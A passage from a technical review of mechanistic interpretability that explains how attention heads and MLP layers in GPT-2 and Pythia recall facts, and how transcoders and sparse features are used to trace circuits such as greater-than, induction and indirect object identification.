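- Relation heads read from the relation and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the last position also raise many answers of the right type.

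An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", suppose subject heads add 2 to the scores of "France" and "Paris", and relation heads add 2 to "France" and "Belgium". "France" then gets 4 and the other two get 2, which makes "France" about 7.4 times as probable as either. Pythia 2.8B actually ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. A model that cleanly selected one attribute would be unlikely to rank a city so high.

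There is good evidence that the relation also controls the extraction. Blocking attention to the relation and other non-subject tokens more than halved the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied 18 models and 15 tasks, two of them factual recall. They took the residual stream at the last position in a middle layer of one prompt and inserted it into another prompt with a different question. The models tended to answer the first prompt's question using the second prompt's content. In 98 of 106 pairs of model and task, the right answer kept at least 70% of its original probability when they forced the model to work in these two stages. The middle layers at the last position evidently hold the request, and later layers use it. Because the intervention replaces the whole stream, it doesn't show whether the stream holds a query or a set of candidate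 answers that relation heads have already written there.

The two views can both be right about different parts of the prediction. The Google DeepMind team scored heads by the difference between two sports, which cannot detect a relation head that adds the same amount to every sport. Their circuit explains how the model picks basketball over baseball, while the additive contributions help explain why it names a sport at all. Chughtai and colleagues do not estimate how much each mechanism matters, and they describe the boundary of the mixed category as fuzzy. Their measure also covers only direct effects on the logits, so it does not capture any effect a relation head has by changing the queries of later heads.

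Both studies used Pythia 2.8B, and their findings overlap on at least one head, 22.17. Chughtai and colleagues found that it extracts basketball and no other sport, and the Google DeepMind team found it consistently important only for basketball players.

The additive view only partly changes the account of composition through MLP layers. Subject heads still read what the MLP layers have added at the subject, so the chain from gathering heads through MLP layers to extracting heads still holds for them. Relation heads bypass this chain, since their output hardly depends on the subject. The share of factual recall that the chain mediates would then depend on whether we measure the right answer's score, which includes the relation heads' contribution, or its lead over another answer of the same type.

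### Heads that activate particular neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) traced the first half of such a chain to single neurons in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They looked for "next-token neurons", whose output vector lines up with the embedding of one token, so that they raise that token's score when active. They studied three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 best-matching neurons from each of the last five layers and collected the 20 text passages that activated each neuron most.

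For each passage, Neo and colleagues scored every earlier head by the dot product of its output with the neuron's reading weights. This is the $r \cdot \Delta s$ of the three-coordinate example, using the head's whole output rather than a change in that output. A head counted as active if it scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The researchers kept heads that were active on between 25% and 75% of a neuron's passages, and asked GPT-4 to describe what distinguished the passages where each head was active.

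One head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". Different heads can also activate the same neuron in different contexts. For example, one head activates the neuron for "number" in rankings ("debuted at number one"), and another activates it in identifiers ("passport number").

As a check, GPT-4 used each description to predict whether the head would be active on ten new passages. The average score was 0.575, where guessing gives 0.5, so most descriptions were only slightly informative. GPT-4 failed on heads that respond to repeated phrases, as induction heads do, because every passage contained a different phrase. Setting a head's output to zero lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on passages where the head was active than on passages where it was inactive, and the difference was statistically significant in all three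 sizes of GPT-2. The changes were small, possibly because other heads do similar work.

The paths in this study end at the output, so they provide no evidence about later heads. The evidence that the neuron is the intermediate step is also indirect, because removing a head also removes any effects that bypass the neuron. The study uses the passages on which the neuron is most active. The neuron is already on in these passages, so a change in its input changes its output almost proportionally, and the dot product is a good guide to the head's influence. It is a poorer guide near the neuron's threshold.

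### Inside the lookup

Nanda and colleagues tried to explain MLP layers 2 to 6 neuron by neuron, and report that they largely failed. They compared neurons' responses to a full name, such as "Michael Jordan", with their responses to names that share only one part of it. The input to the neurons that feed the sport classifier directly already depended on the combination of first and last name. Earlier neurons must have done some of the combining, so the signal passes through several MLP layers in a row.

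They also tested whether the first few layers only scramble each name into a distinctive code that later layers look up. If so, the sport of unfamiliar athletes should be unreadable in the early layers. It became steadily more readable across those layers, so the strict version of the idea is wrong.

Nanda and colleagues best describe these layers as a table that assigns a vector to each known name, much as the embedding does for single tokens. The weights are the same for every prompt, but the description contains no general rule, only one entry per person. They argue that this is to be expected, since knowing one athlete's sport barely helps predict another's. They gave up on explaining the mechanism after six to seven months of full-time-equivalent work, and note that 1,500 facts are few compared with the roughly 10,000 neurons in each of the five layers.

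They did not try sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features. They thought an extremely wide one might learn a feature for each person but would still not explain the computation. If a feature is spread across many neurons, tracing how the layer produces it means understanding every neuron in the layer. Transcoders avoid that step by replacing the neurons with their own features.

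## Transcoders in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to replace MLP layers and traced circuits through the transcoders instead of the neurons. Most of their circuit analysis, including their study of the greater-than task, was on GPT-2 small.

### Why gradients through an MLP layer depend on the prompt

Suppose an analyst has found one feature in the stream before an MLP layer and another in the layer's output, and wants to know how strongly the earlier feature drives the later one. A common estimate multiplies the earlier feature's activation $z$ by the gradient of the later feature's activation $z'$, which is the rate at which $z'$ changes as $z$ changes. With $y$ for the MLP layer's output, the estimate is

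$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The later feature reads $y$ along a fixed direction, so $\partial z'/\partial y$ causes no trouble. But $\partial y/\partial z$ runs through the neurons. If neuron $n$ reads the stream with weights $r_n$ and bias $b_n$ and writes the vector $w_n$, a small change $\Delta x$ in the stream changes the layer's output by

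$$\sum_n \sigma'(r_n \cdot x + b_n)\; w_n\,(r_n \cdot \Delta x)$$

The slope $\sigma'$ of the activation function is close to 0 for a silent neuron and close to 1 for a strongly active one. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and any of their slopes can change from one prompt to the next.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt may show that this feature activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature could be active on another prompt without any effect. Averaging over many prompts gives a general number but does not show what happened on any one of them.

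### What a transcoder computes

A transcoder takes the same input $x$ as the MLP layer and computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad\quad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of $z(x)$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector $e_i$, which together with a bias determines how active the feature is. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, which the transcoder scales by the activation and adds to the output. Training minimises

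$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises differences from the real layer's output. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda_1$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. A sparse autoencoder has the same architecture but reconstructs its own input, so it describes what the activations contain rather than how the layer computes them.

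The transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues compared with autoencoders had 32 features per residual stream dimension. In GPT-2 small, that is 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of MLP neurons.

A transcoder is a kind of MLP layer, so its gradient also depends on the input. But each feature's slope is either 0 or 1, and nearly all are 0. In a transcoder for Pythia 410M, an average of 44 features out of 32,768 were active on each token. An analyst can list the active features and look up their vectors, which are the same for every input.

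### The attribution formula

A feature $j$ in a later transcoder, with encoder vector $e'_j$ and bias $b'_j$, has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(e'_j \cdot x + b'_j)$ on input $x$. When the feature is active, the ReLU passes its argument through unchanged, so the activation is $e'_j \cdot x + b'_j$.

The stream $x$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so this expression splits into one part for each earlier component. If the transcoder for an earlier MLP layer is accurate enough to stand in for the layer, that layer's part splits further into one term for each feature $i$:

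$$z_i(x)\;\bigl(d_i \cdot e'_j\bigr)$$

The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights of the two transcoders, so the analyst can compute it once for all prompts. The dot product replaces the gradient through 3,072 neurons.

The derivation assumes that the later feature is active. If it is inactive, the formula still returns a number for each earlier feature, although the later feature outputs nothing. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces circuits in image generators, decomposes the value that enters the ReLU, $e'_j \cdot x + b'_j$. The terms still add up to this value when the feature is inactive, and they show which earlier features are suppressing it.

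Replacing $d_i$ with token embeddings scores every token in the vocabulary without using a prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one feature in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

The formula also extends through an attention head. Suppose a head at position $t$ reads from position $s$ with weight $A_{ts}$ and has the OV matrix $W_{OV}$. Its contribution to the later feature is

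$$A_{ts}\;\bigl(W_{OV}^\top e'_j\bigr) \cdot x_s$$

The vector $W_{OV}^\top e'_j$ is also fixed, and it acts like the encoder vector of a new feature at the position the head reads from. Its dot product with the decoder vector of any earlier feature measures how strongly the head could pass that feature on to feature $j$.

### A path from head to feature to head

The same steps describe a route from one head to another through an MLP layer. The sender $S$ reads from position $p$ and writes at position $q$, where feature $i$ of the transcoder responds. The receiver $R$ at position $t$ then reads from $q$.

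1. The sender adds $A^{S}_{qp}\, W^{S}_{OV}\, x_p$ to the stream at $q$.
2. The feature reads this with its encoder vector $e_i$. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not. The sender's part of the activation is $g_i\, A^{S}_{qp}\; e_i^\top W^{S}_{OV}\, x_p$.
3. The feature writes this amount along its decoder vector $d_i$.
4. The receiver moves it to position $t$, with weight $A^{R}_{tq}$ and matrix $W^{R}_{OV}$.

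Multiplying the steps together gives the sender's V-composition with the receiver through feature $i$:

$$\underbrace{A^{R}_{tq}\; g_i\; A^{S}_{qp}\; c}_{\text{depends on the prompt}}\;\; \underbrace{W^{R}_{OV}\, d_i\, e_i^\top\, W^{S}_{OV}}_{\text{weights only}}\;\; x_p$$

The factor $c$ combines the scales that layer normalisation applies before the sender, the MLP layer and the receiver. The stream $x_p$ also varies with the prompt, but it is a sum of embeddings, earlier decoder vectors and head outputs. For any chosen embedding or decoder vector, everything after the brace is a fixed vector.

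In K-composition, the feature's output changes the receiver's key at $q$. Up to a constant, the attention score between $t$ and $q$ changes by

$$A^{S}_{qp}\; g_i\; c\; \bigl(x_t^\top W^{R}_{QK}\, d_i\bigr)\bigl(e_i^\top W^{S}_{OV}\, x_p\bigr)$$

The new factor $x_t$ is the stream that supplies the query from a different position. In Q-composition, the sender and the feature act at $t$, and the varying factor is the stream that supplies the key. In both cases, the softmax turns the score into an attention weight that also depends on the scores of all other positions.

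| Factor | Enters | Same for every prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's OV matrix | V, K and Q | Yes |
| Encoder and decoder vectors | V, K and Q | Yes |
| Receiver's OV matrix | V | Yes |
| Receiver's QK matrix | K and Q | Yes |
| Sender's attention weight | V, K and Q | No |
| Whether the feature is active | V, K and Q | No |
| Normalisation scales | V, K and Q | No |
| Receiver's attention weight | V | No |
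| Stream on the other side of the query–key product | K and Q | No |

Dunefsky and colleagues record the attention patterns on a prompt and hold them fixed, and they estimate the normalisation scales from the same run. Because the patterns are fixed, their method captures V-composition but not Q- or K-composition, which act by changing the patterns. They accept this limitation because they consider knowing what a head copies already very informative. In the IOI circuit, the method could trace the signal from induction heads into the values of the S-inhibition heads, but not the signal from the S-inhibition heads into the queries of the name movers.

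### The toy example again

In the three-coordinate example, a transcoder with a single feature can copy the MLP layer exactly. The feature has encoder vector $(1, 1, 0)$, bias −1.5 and decoder vector $(0, 0, 4)$. The sender writes $(0, 1, 0)$ and the receiver reads $0.5\,x_2 + x_3$. The receiver reads 4 from the decoder vector, and the dot product of the encoder vector with the sender's output is 1, so the fixed product for this path is $4 \times 1 = 4$.

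| Stream begins at | Feature's activation with the sender | Fixed product | Effect of the sender through the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |

The last column is the drop in the receiver's reading from removing the sender, counting only the part that passes through the feature. When the stream starts at $(0, 0, 0)$, the feature never switches on, so the path carries nothing, although its fixed product is still 4.

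In the middle row, the feature is active, so the attribution formula applies, but it does not correctly predict the effect of removing the sender. The formula assigns 4 to the sender, 4 to the starting stream and −6 to the bias, which correctly add up to the 2 that the feature adds to the receiver's reading. Removing the sender lowers the reading by 2 rather than 4, because the feature's activation falls from 0.5 to 0 and cannot fall further. The formula predicts the effect of removing a component only if the later feature is active both before and after the removal.

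So even with a perfect transcoder, a mediated route still depends on the input. The transcoder gives the route a fixed strength, but the route operates only when the feature is active.

### Do the features mean anything?

That condition is useful only if someone can describe when the feature is active. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia 410M and 50 from a sparse autoencoder trained on the input to the same MLP layer. They shuffled the features, looked at the text that activated each one most, and judged whether the feature had a recognisable pattern before checking which of the two it came from.

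| Judgement | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The difference between 41 and 38 could easily be chance, but the comparison shows that the transcoder's features were about as easy to interpret as an autoencoder's, at nearly the same sparsity and accuracy. Sixteen of the autoencoder's interpretable features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's.

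A harder test is to work out what a feature does without seeing the text that activates it. The researchers did this for nine features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They could use weights, activations and circuits, but could refer to prompts only by number.

For feature 355, they began with token 37 of one prompt, where the feature was strongly active. Their algorithm computed how much every earlier feature, head and embedding contributed, kept the largest contributors and repeated the process on those. The strongest contributions at token 37 came from two layer-0 features whose top de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. Heads also brought in information about a year at token 36, a surname at token 35 and an opening bracket at token 31. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. Its top examples included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn,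 1984)", which turned out to be the prompt they had started from.

The circuit carried information about the year to the semicolon through head 5.6 on the first prompt and through head 2.9 on a second. The fixed connections through both heads exist on every prompt, but the attention patterns determine which head carries the information. Tracing only one prompt would have missed one of the two heads.

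The researchers scored five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One of the successes was a correct prediction that the feature would be largely uninterpretable. In seven studies they also barred themselves from looking at which layer-0 features were active, because these nearly reveal the words of the prompt.

One failure involved a feature that depended heavily on earlier tokens. The researchers predicted that it responds to phrases like "with a total estimated", which fitted the strongest examples but not the weaker ones. The feature turned out to track a broader local context. They also report that connections traced back through attention heads were generally harder to interpret than those at the current token. This matters for composition between heads because every such path passes through at least two heads.

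### The greater-than circuit

On the greater-than task, the transcoder can be compared with Hanna, Liu and Variengien's analysis of the same MLP layers in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They measured performance as the total probability of the two-digit years after the start year minus the total for all the others. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

Their circuit consists of head 9.1, six other heads and MLP layers 8 to 11. When they ran the model with the start year changed to "01" everywhere except along the circuit's paths, it still scored 72.7%. When they instead gave "01" to the circuit and the real year to everything else, the score fell to −36.6%.

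The heads attend to the start year and copy it. Multiplying their output by the unembedding gives the start year the highest score. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years above it, while MLP layer 11 favours roughly the first 50 of those years. MLP layer 8 works mainly through later MLP layers. Patching its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14%, and patching its paths through later MLP layers lowered it by 39%.

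No single neuron in MLP layer 10 can compute greater-than. Each neuron always writes the same vector, so its activation only scales one fixed pattern of scores over the years, but the correct pattern changes shape with the start year. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons together produce roughly the correct pattern.

The circuit also works on more than one type of sentence. With everything outside it patched, GPT-2 small recovered 98.8% of its performance on "The <noun> started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for two digits, and 88.9% on a similar sentence about prices. On a list of increasing years it recovered 67.8%, and adding MLP layer 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. The same circuit is also active on "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where the model still prefers later years even though they are wrong.

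Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to revisit the task. On a single prompt, their algorithm gave high attribution to features in MLP layer 10, which received their input through head 9.1, in agreement with the original circuit. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the layer-10 features whose activations varied most across them.

For each of these features, they ranked the layer-0 features by the strength of the connection through head 9.1:

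$$d_i^{(0)} \cdot \bigl(W_{OV}^{9.1}\bigr)^\top e_j^{(10)}$$

This number depends only on the model's weights. The layer-0 features with the strongest connections had two-digit numbers among their top de-embeddings, even though only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The researchers had not expected such a clear result from the weights alone.

For the three layer-10 features that varied most, they compared the years that activate each feature with the years whose scores it raises. Each feature responds to start years in a certain range, then raises the scores of later years and lowers those of earlier ones. This suggests a simple approximate mechanism where a handful of features each cover one range of start years.

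The calculation covers only one type of route, from MLP layer 0 at the year's position straight to head 9.1, and from there straight to MLP layer 10. It skips the MLP layers in between, although some heads in the original circuit read from MLP layers 1 to 3 at the year's position. It also doesn't explain why head 9.1 attends to the year. The researchers chose the layer-10 features by running the 100 prompts, not from the weights.

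To compare the transcoder with neurons, they took the 100 features and the 100 neurons of MLP layer 10 that varied most across the prompts. For each $k$ up to 100, they set all but the top $k$ to zero and measured performance. The features did better with fewer than 24 units. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons.

Performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, number 5315. This feature raises the scores of all years about equally, so it does not help separate later years from earlier ones. Leaving it out removed the drop, but the researchers identified it only after seeing the results. The transcoder never recovered the model's full performance, with or without that feature. The test may also understate how well a few well-chosen neurons can do, because the researchers ranked neurons by variance,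 which is not the same as importance, while Hanna and colleagues had chosen theirs by path patching.

### Approximation error

These results describe the transcoder, and they apply to GPT-2 small only as far as the transcoder matches it. In three models, including GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders disturb the model's predictions no more than sparse autoencoders do at the same sparsity. That test replaces one MLP layer at a time, but a path from head to feature to head often crosses several layers, and errors in one layer change the input to the next.

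In the blind studies, feature 355 had an activation of about 12 on citations in the original model, but only about 4.9 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers. Another feature activated strongly on "He was caught" (19.97) and barely on "He caught the ball" (0.81). With transcoders in place, the values were 16.45 and 9.00, so most of the contrast between the two uses of "caught" disappeared. Telling them apart requires information from "was", which an attention head has to move to the later token.

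Replacing every MLP layer with transcoders can raise a model's loss substantially. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained transcoders for a version of Pythia 410M that identifies cell types from lists of genes. The model's loss was 2.48 originally, 4.63 with transcoders in place of all MLP layers, and 12.67 with no MLP layers. The transcoders closed 79% of the gap between having no MLP layers and the original model, but loss was still 2.15 higher than the original, so on a typical prediction the right token got about one-ninth of its original probability. These transcoders had 8 features per dimension, not 32, so wider ones might do better.

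Errors can be smaller when a transcoder has less to model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoders to model only the change that further training made to a model's MLP layers. With ten active features on average, the top prediction of the model using these transcoders differed from the further-trained model's on 9.2% of tokens, compared with 39.2% for the model before that training. Replacing only some layers always gave smaller errors than replacing all of them, which suggests that errors inside the model did not build up and then cancel before the output.

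One reply to this objection is to keep the errors in the calculation. For a given prompt, Mazur and colleagues record the difference between each MLP layer's output and its transcoder's output, and add it back as a separate source. The model's output on that prompt then does not change, and the attributions show how much of a result comes from the errors.

But the recorded error is specific to one prompt, and no fixed pair of vectors describes it. It would also change if an experimenter patched the sender, because the MLP layer and the transcoder would respond differently to the patch. Holding the error at its recorded value therefore omits the part of the sender's influence that passes through it.

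*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a useful way to check a full set of transcoders by comparing three procedures. In the first, each transcoder reads the original model's residual stream. In the second, each reads a stream that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders. In the third, the experimenter replaces only one layer at a time. If the transcoders copied every layer's computation exactly, all three procedures would give similar results.

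### Same output, different mechanism

A transcoder could also be accurate on its training data and still compute the output in a different way from the MLP layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small case where this happens. His model takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, which needs two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

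A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same point $p$, which is 1 on the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature handles $p$ instead of three, even though the model does not treat $p$ specially.

Such a feature would mislead an analysis of composition by indicating a route between heads that does not exist. Suppose a sender head writes to the first coordinate and a receiver head reads the second. The real layer computes the second output from the second input alone, so no route through the MLP connects the two heads on any prompt. But the extra feature reads the first coordinate and writes to the second, so the fixed product for this path, which is the same for every prompt, is positive.

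Olah notes that transcoders have limited room to diverge, since each one has to match the real stream after a single nonlinear step. He tested a remedy based on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that measure how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of $d_i e_i^\top$ over the active features, which is also the middle part of the head-to-head formula above. Penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's during training removed the extra feature. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because neurons that each take part in several features would add small entries that an analyst has no reason to copy.

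Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well Jacobians match for 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In later layers, many features were near copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors both close to the neuron's own. These features were a minority of each transcoder but accounted for around half of all activations in those layers.

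In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The neuron copies alone also reached about 0.3, while all other features together reached about 0.05. For small changes, the MLP layer's Jacobian determines how a head influences a later head through that layer. Features that do not match this Jacobian are therefore poor evidence about that influence, even when their top examples are easy to interpret.

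The same study retrained transcoders from a different random start. About 9,800 of the 32,000 features in the narrowest transcoder reappeared, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. In a transcoder with a million features, only 22,000 reappeared. If a feature depends on the random start, so do its dot products with other features. Those dot products are the same for every prompt but can change between training runs.

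These numbers should be read with some caution. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the MLP layer's own most active neurons matched the Jacobian as well as the transcoder did, or better. Those neurons' terms are part of the Jacobian, so the comparison favours them. Many of the features that were not neuron copies represented recognisable things that neurons did not, such as particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test GPT-2 small, whose MLP layers have a simpler design. Its greater-than features are in layer 10 of 12, where neuron copies would be likely if the pattern carries over, yet a few of these features outperformed the same number of neurons.

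*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides more favourable evidence, using a model built so that the true MLP computation is known. Its MLP output is a sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder recovered these vectors with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than a sparse autoencoder's. This tests only the decoder, and a layer with few active neurons already has the form that a transcoder assumes. The outlook is less certain for cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows them rewriting multi-step circuits as sums of single steps in a toy model.

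For a given pair of heads, an experimenter could test the transcoder directly by patching the sender and comparing how the outputs of the real MLP layer and the transcoder change along the directions that the receiver reads. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only Jacobians, which describe small changes, and did not test interventions as large as patching a head.

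## Induction and indirect object identification redrawn with sparse features

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced GPT-2 small's MLP neurons with features but left the outputs of its attention heads as dense vectors. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also broke the heads' outputs into features. They trained a transcoder (which they first called a "skip SAE") for each of the 12 MLP layers, and sparse autoencoders for the word embeddings and the output of each attention layer. Each component's contribution to the residual stream is then a sum of features plus an error. This lets an analyst redraw the induction and IOI circuits as links between features and look for transcoder features that sit between two heads.

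### Building the graph

At any token position, the residual stream is

$$x = p + \sum_S \Bigl( \sum_i a_i^S\, d_i^S + \varepsilon^S \Bigr)$$

Here $S$ runs over the earlier components, $a_i^S$ and $d_i^S$ are the activation and decoder vector of feature $i$, $\varepsilon^S$ is the part of the component's output that its features do not reconstruct, and $p$ is the positional embedding.

Ge and colleagues run the model once on a prompt, with transcoders in place of the MLP layers, and record the attention patterns and the active features. They then hold the patterns fixed and ignore every inactive feature, which makes the remaining steps linear. Each active feature becomes a node, and the weight of an edge is the amount that one unit of the earlier feature adds to the later one.

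| Edge | Weight | What the prompt decides |
|---|---|---|
| Feature $v$ to transcoder feature $u$ at the same position | $d_v \cdot e_u$ | Whether $u$ is active |
| Feature $v$ at position $s$ to attention-output feature $u$ at position $t$, through one head | $A_{ts}\; e_u^\top W_{OV}\, d_v$ | Attention weight $A_{ts}$, and whether $u$ is active |
| Features $v$ at $t$ and $w$ at $s$ to a head's attention score | $a_v\, a_w\; d_v^\top W_{QK}\, d_w$ | Both activations |

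The last row involves a product of two activations, so it cannot be an edge in a linear graph. Ge and colleagues first find the important features, treating the attention patterns as fixed. For the heads that carried those features, they then rank the feature pairs that contribute to the attention scores. The graph therefore never compares the contributions of Q- and K-composition with those of V-composition.

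Ge and colleagues use "local circuit" for one that explains why a single intermediate feature is active. The "global" circuits in their title appear to be the end-to-end ones, which run from the tokens to a logit. Each graph of either kind applies to only one prompt, which they list as a limitation that comes with finer detail.

### Hierarchical attribution

A full graph has far too many nodes to read. The usual solution is to score each feature by its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then delete all features that score below a threshold. But a feature's score can come from its effect on the output through other features that the same threshold deletes.

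Suppose we delete features that score below 1. Feature A raises feature C's contribution to the output by 4 and another feature lowers it by 3.5, so C adds 0.5. Feature A also adds 0.6 to the output through feature B. Standard attribution deletes C but keeps A with a score of 4.6, even though 4 of that came through C. Hierarchical attribution works backwards from the output, deleting features as it goes. It removes C first and blocks the gradient there, so A scores 0.6 and is deleted too.

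In a linear graph, the scores of the starting nodes add up to the output, so the analyst can calculate how much of a logit the pruned graph explains without running the model again. The published formula omits the encoders' biases, which must be counted as starting nodes for the sum to be exact. In the three-coordinate example, the sender and the starting stream together contributed 8 and the bias contributed −6, so omitting the bias would give 8 instead of 2.

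Ge and colleagues point out that this check avoids knockouts, which can trigger backup heads. Without knockouts, however, it does not test what the model would do if a feature were missing. The method also deletes every feature with a negative score, because the threshold is positive, so the final graph omits features that only lower the output.

Their main faithfulness test compares the two pruning methods on 20 IOI prompts at 30 thresholds. Hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the logit than the standard method at a given graph size. This shows that it prunes better, but both methods start from the same approximate graph. The researchers remove all the error terms before pruning, and these terms are not small. The transcoders explain 94% of the variance in the output of MLP layer 0 but only 73–80% from layer 3 onwards, and the attention autoencoders explain between 69%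 and 92%.

All the recovery figures for the three circuits use recorded attention patterns and activations. No test keeps only the fixed parts of the edges (the products of decoder vectors, weight matrices and encoder vectors), so it is unknown how much of each circuit these parts would recover on their own.

### Routes in the three circuits

| Circuit | Source | Receiving head | Input | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
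| Bracket | Bracket features in MLP layer 0 | 1.1 | Values and keys | Starts at a transcoder feature |
| Induction | Features of attention layer 0 | 2.2 | Attention to the previous token | Head to head |
| Induction | Previous-token head 2.2 | 5.1 | Keys | Head to head |
| Induction | "Web" features in MLP layers 0 and 1 | 5.1 | Queries | Starts at a transcoder feature |
| Induction | "M" features, chiefly in MLP layer 0 | 5.1 | Values | Mostly starts at a transcoder feature |
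| IOI | Previous-token heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Keys | Head to head |
| IOI | Induction heads | S-inhibition heads | Values | Head to head |
| IOI | S-inhibition heads | 9.6, 9.9 | Queries | Head to head |
| IOI | Previous-token heads, at the name after "and" | 9.6, 9.9 | Keys | Joined with the name's own features |

The bracket circuit is local, explaining a feature in the output of attention layer 1 that is active inside square brackets and more active inside nested ones. On strings like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature in MLP layer 0 supplies 104.1% of the activation at the "1" tokens, 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". These figures exceed 100% because other contributions are negative, mostly those from a closing-bracket feature in the same MLP layer. Head 1.1 carries most of the signal from both bracket features. It attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because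 a bias term in the head responds to these two features. Of the attention patterns in the paper, this one comes closest to being explained for every prompt.

Analyzing whole heads could show that head 1.1 attends to brackets. The sparse features also show that it counts opening brackets as positive and closing brackets as negative. But only one head takes part after MLP layer 0, so the circuit contains no composition between heads, either direct or through an MLP layer.

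### Induction

The induction example is "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", a feature in the output of attention layer 5 raises the score of "M". One "M" feature in MLP layer 0 supplies 35.0% of that feature's activation, and seven others supply another 33.0%, mostly through head 5.1. To explain why head 5.1 attends to the first "M", Ge and colleagues ranked the feature pairs that contribute to its attention score. The top pairs combine a "Web" feature in the query with a "the previous token was Web" feature in the key. The key features come mainly from head 2.2.

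This is the standard induction mechanism, with K-composition as the only link between the two main heads. MLP layers 2, 3 and 4 lie between head 2.2 and head 5.1, but the leading key features come directly from attention layer 2, without passing through those MLPs. Transcoder features enter on the query and value sides, where they mostly identify a token, which supports treating MLP layer 0 as an extended embedding here. However, some of the transcoder features come from MLP layers 1 and 3, and earlier heads could have influenced them. Ge and colleagues did not trace these features back to heads.

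The matching may also involve more than "Web". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own autoencoders on all 12 attention layers of GPT-2 small and found that head 5.1's features mostly respond to repeats of two or more tokens. They confirmed this without the autoencoders. On random repeated text, head 5.1 gave the token that induction points to less than 0.3 of its attention when one token matched, and over 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5 gave it 0.7 after a single match. On real text, replacing the second-to-last matching token with a random one lowered head 5.1's score from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The WebM sentence repeats "in Web", which is two tokens, so the pairs that match "Web" alone probably explain only part of why head 5.1 attends to "M".

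### Indirect object identification

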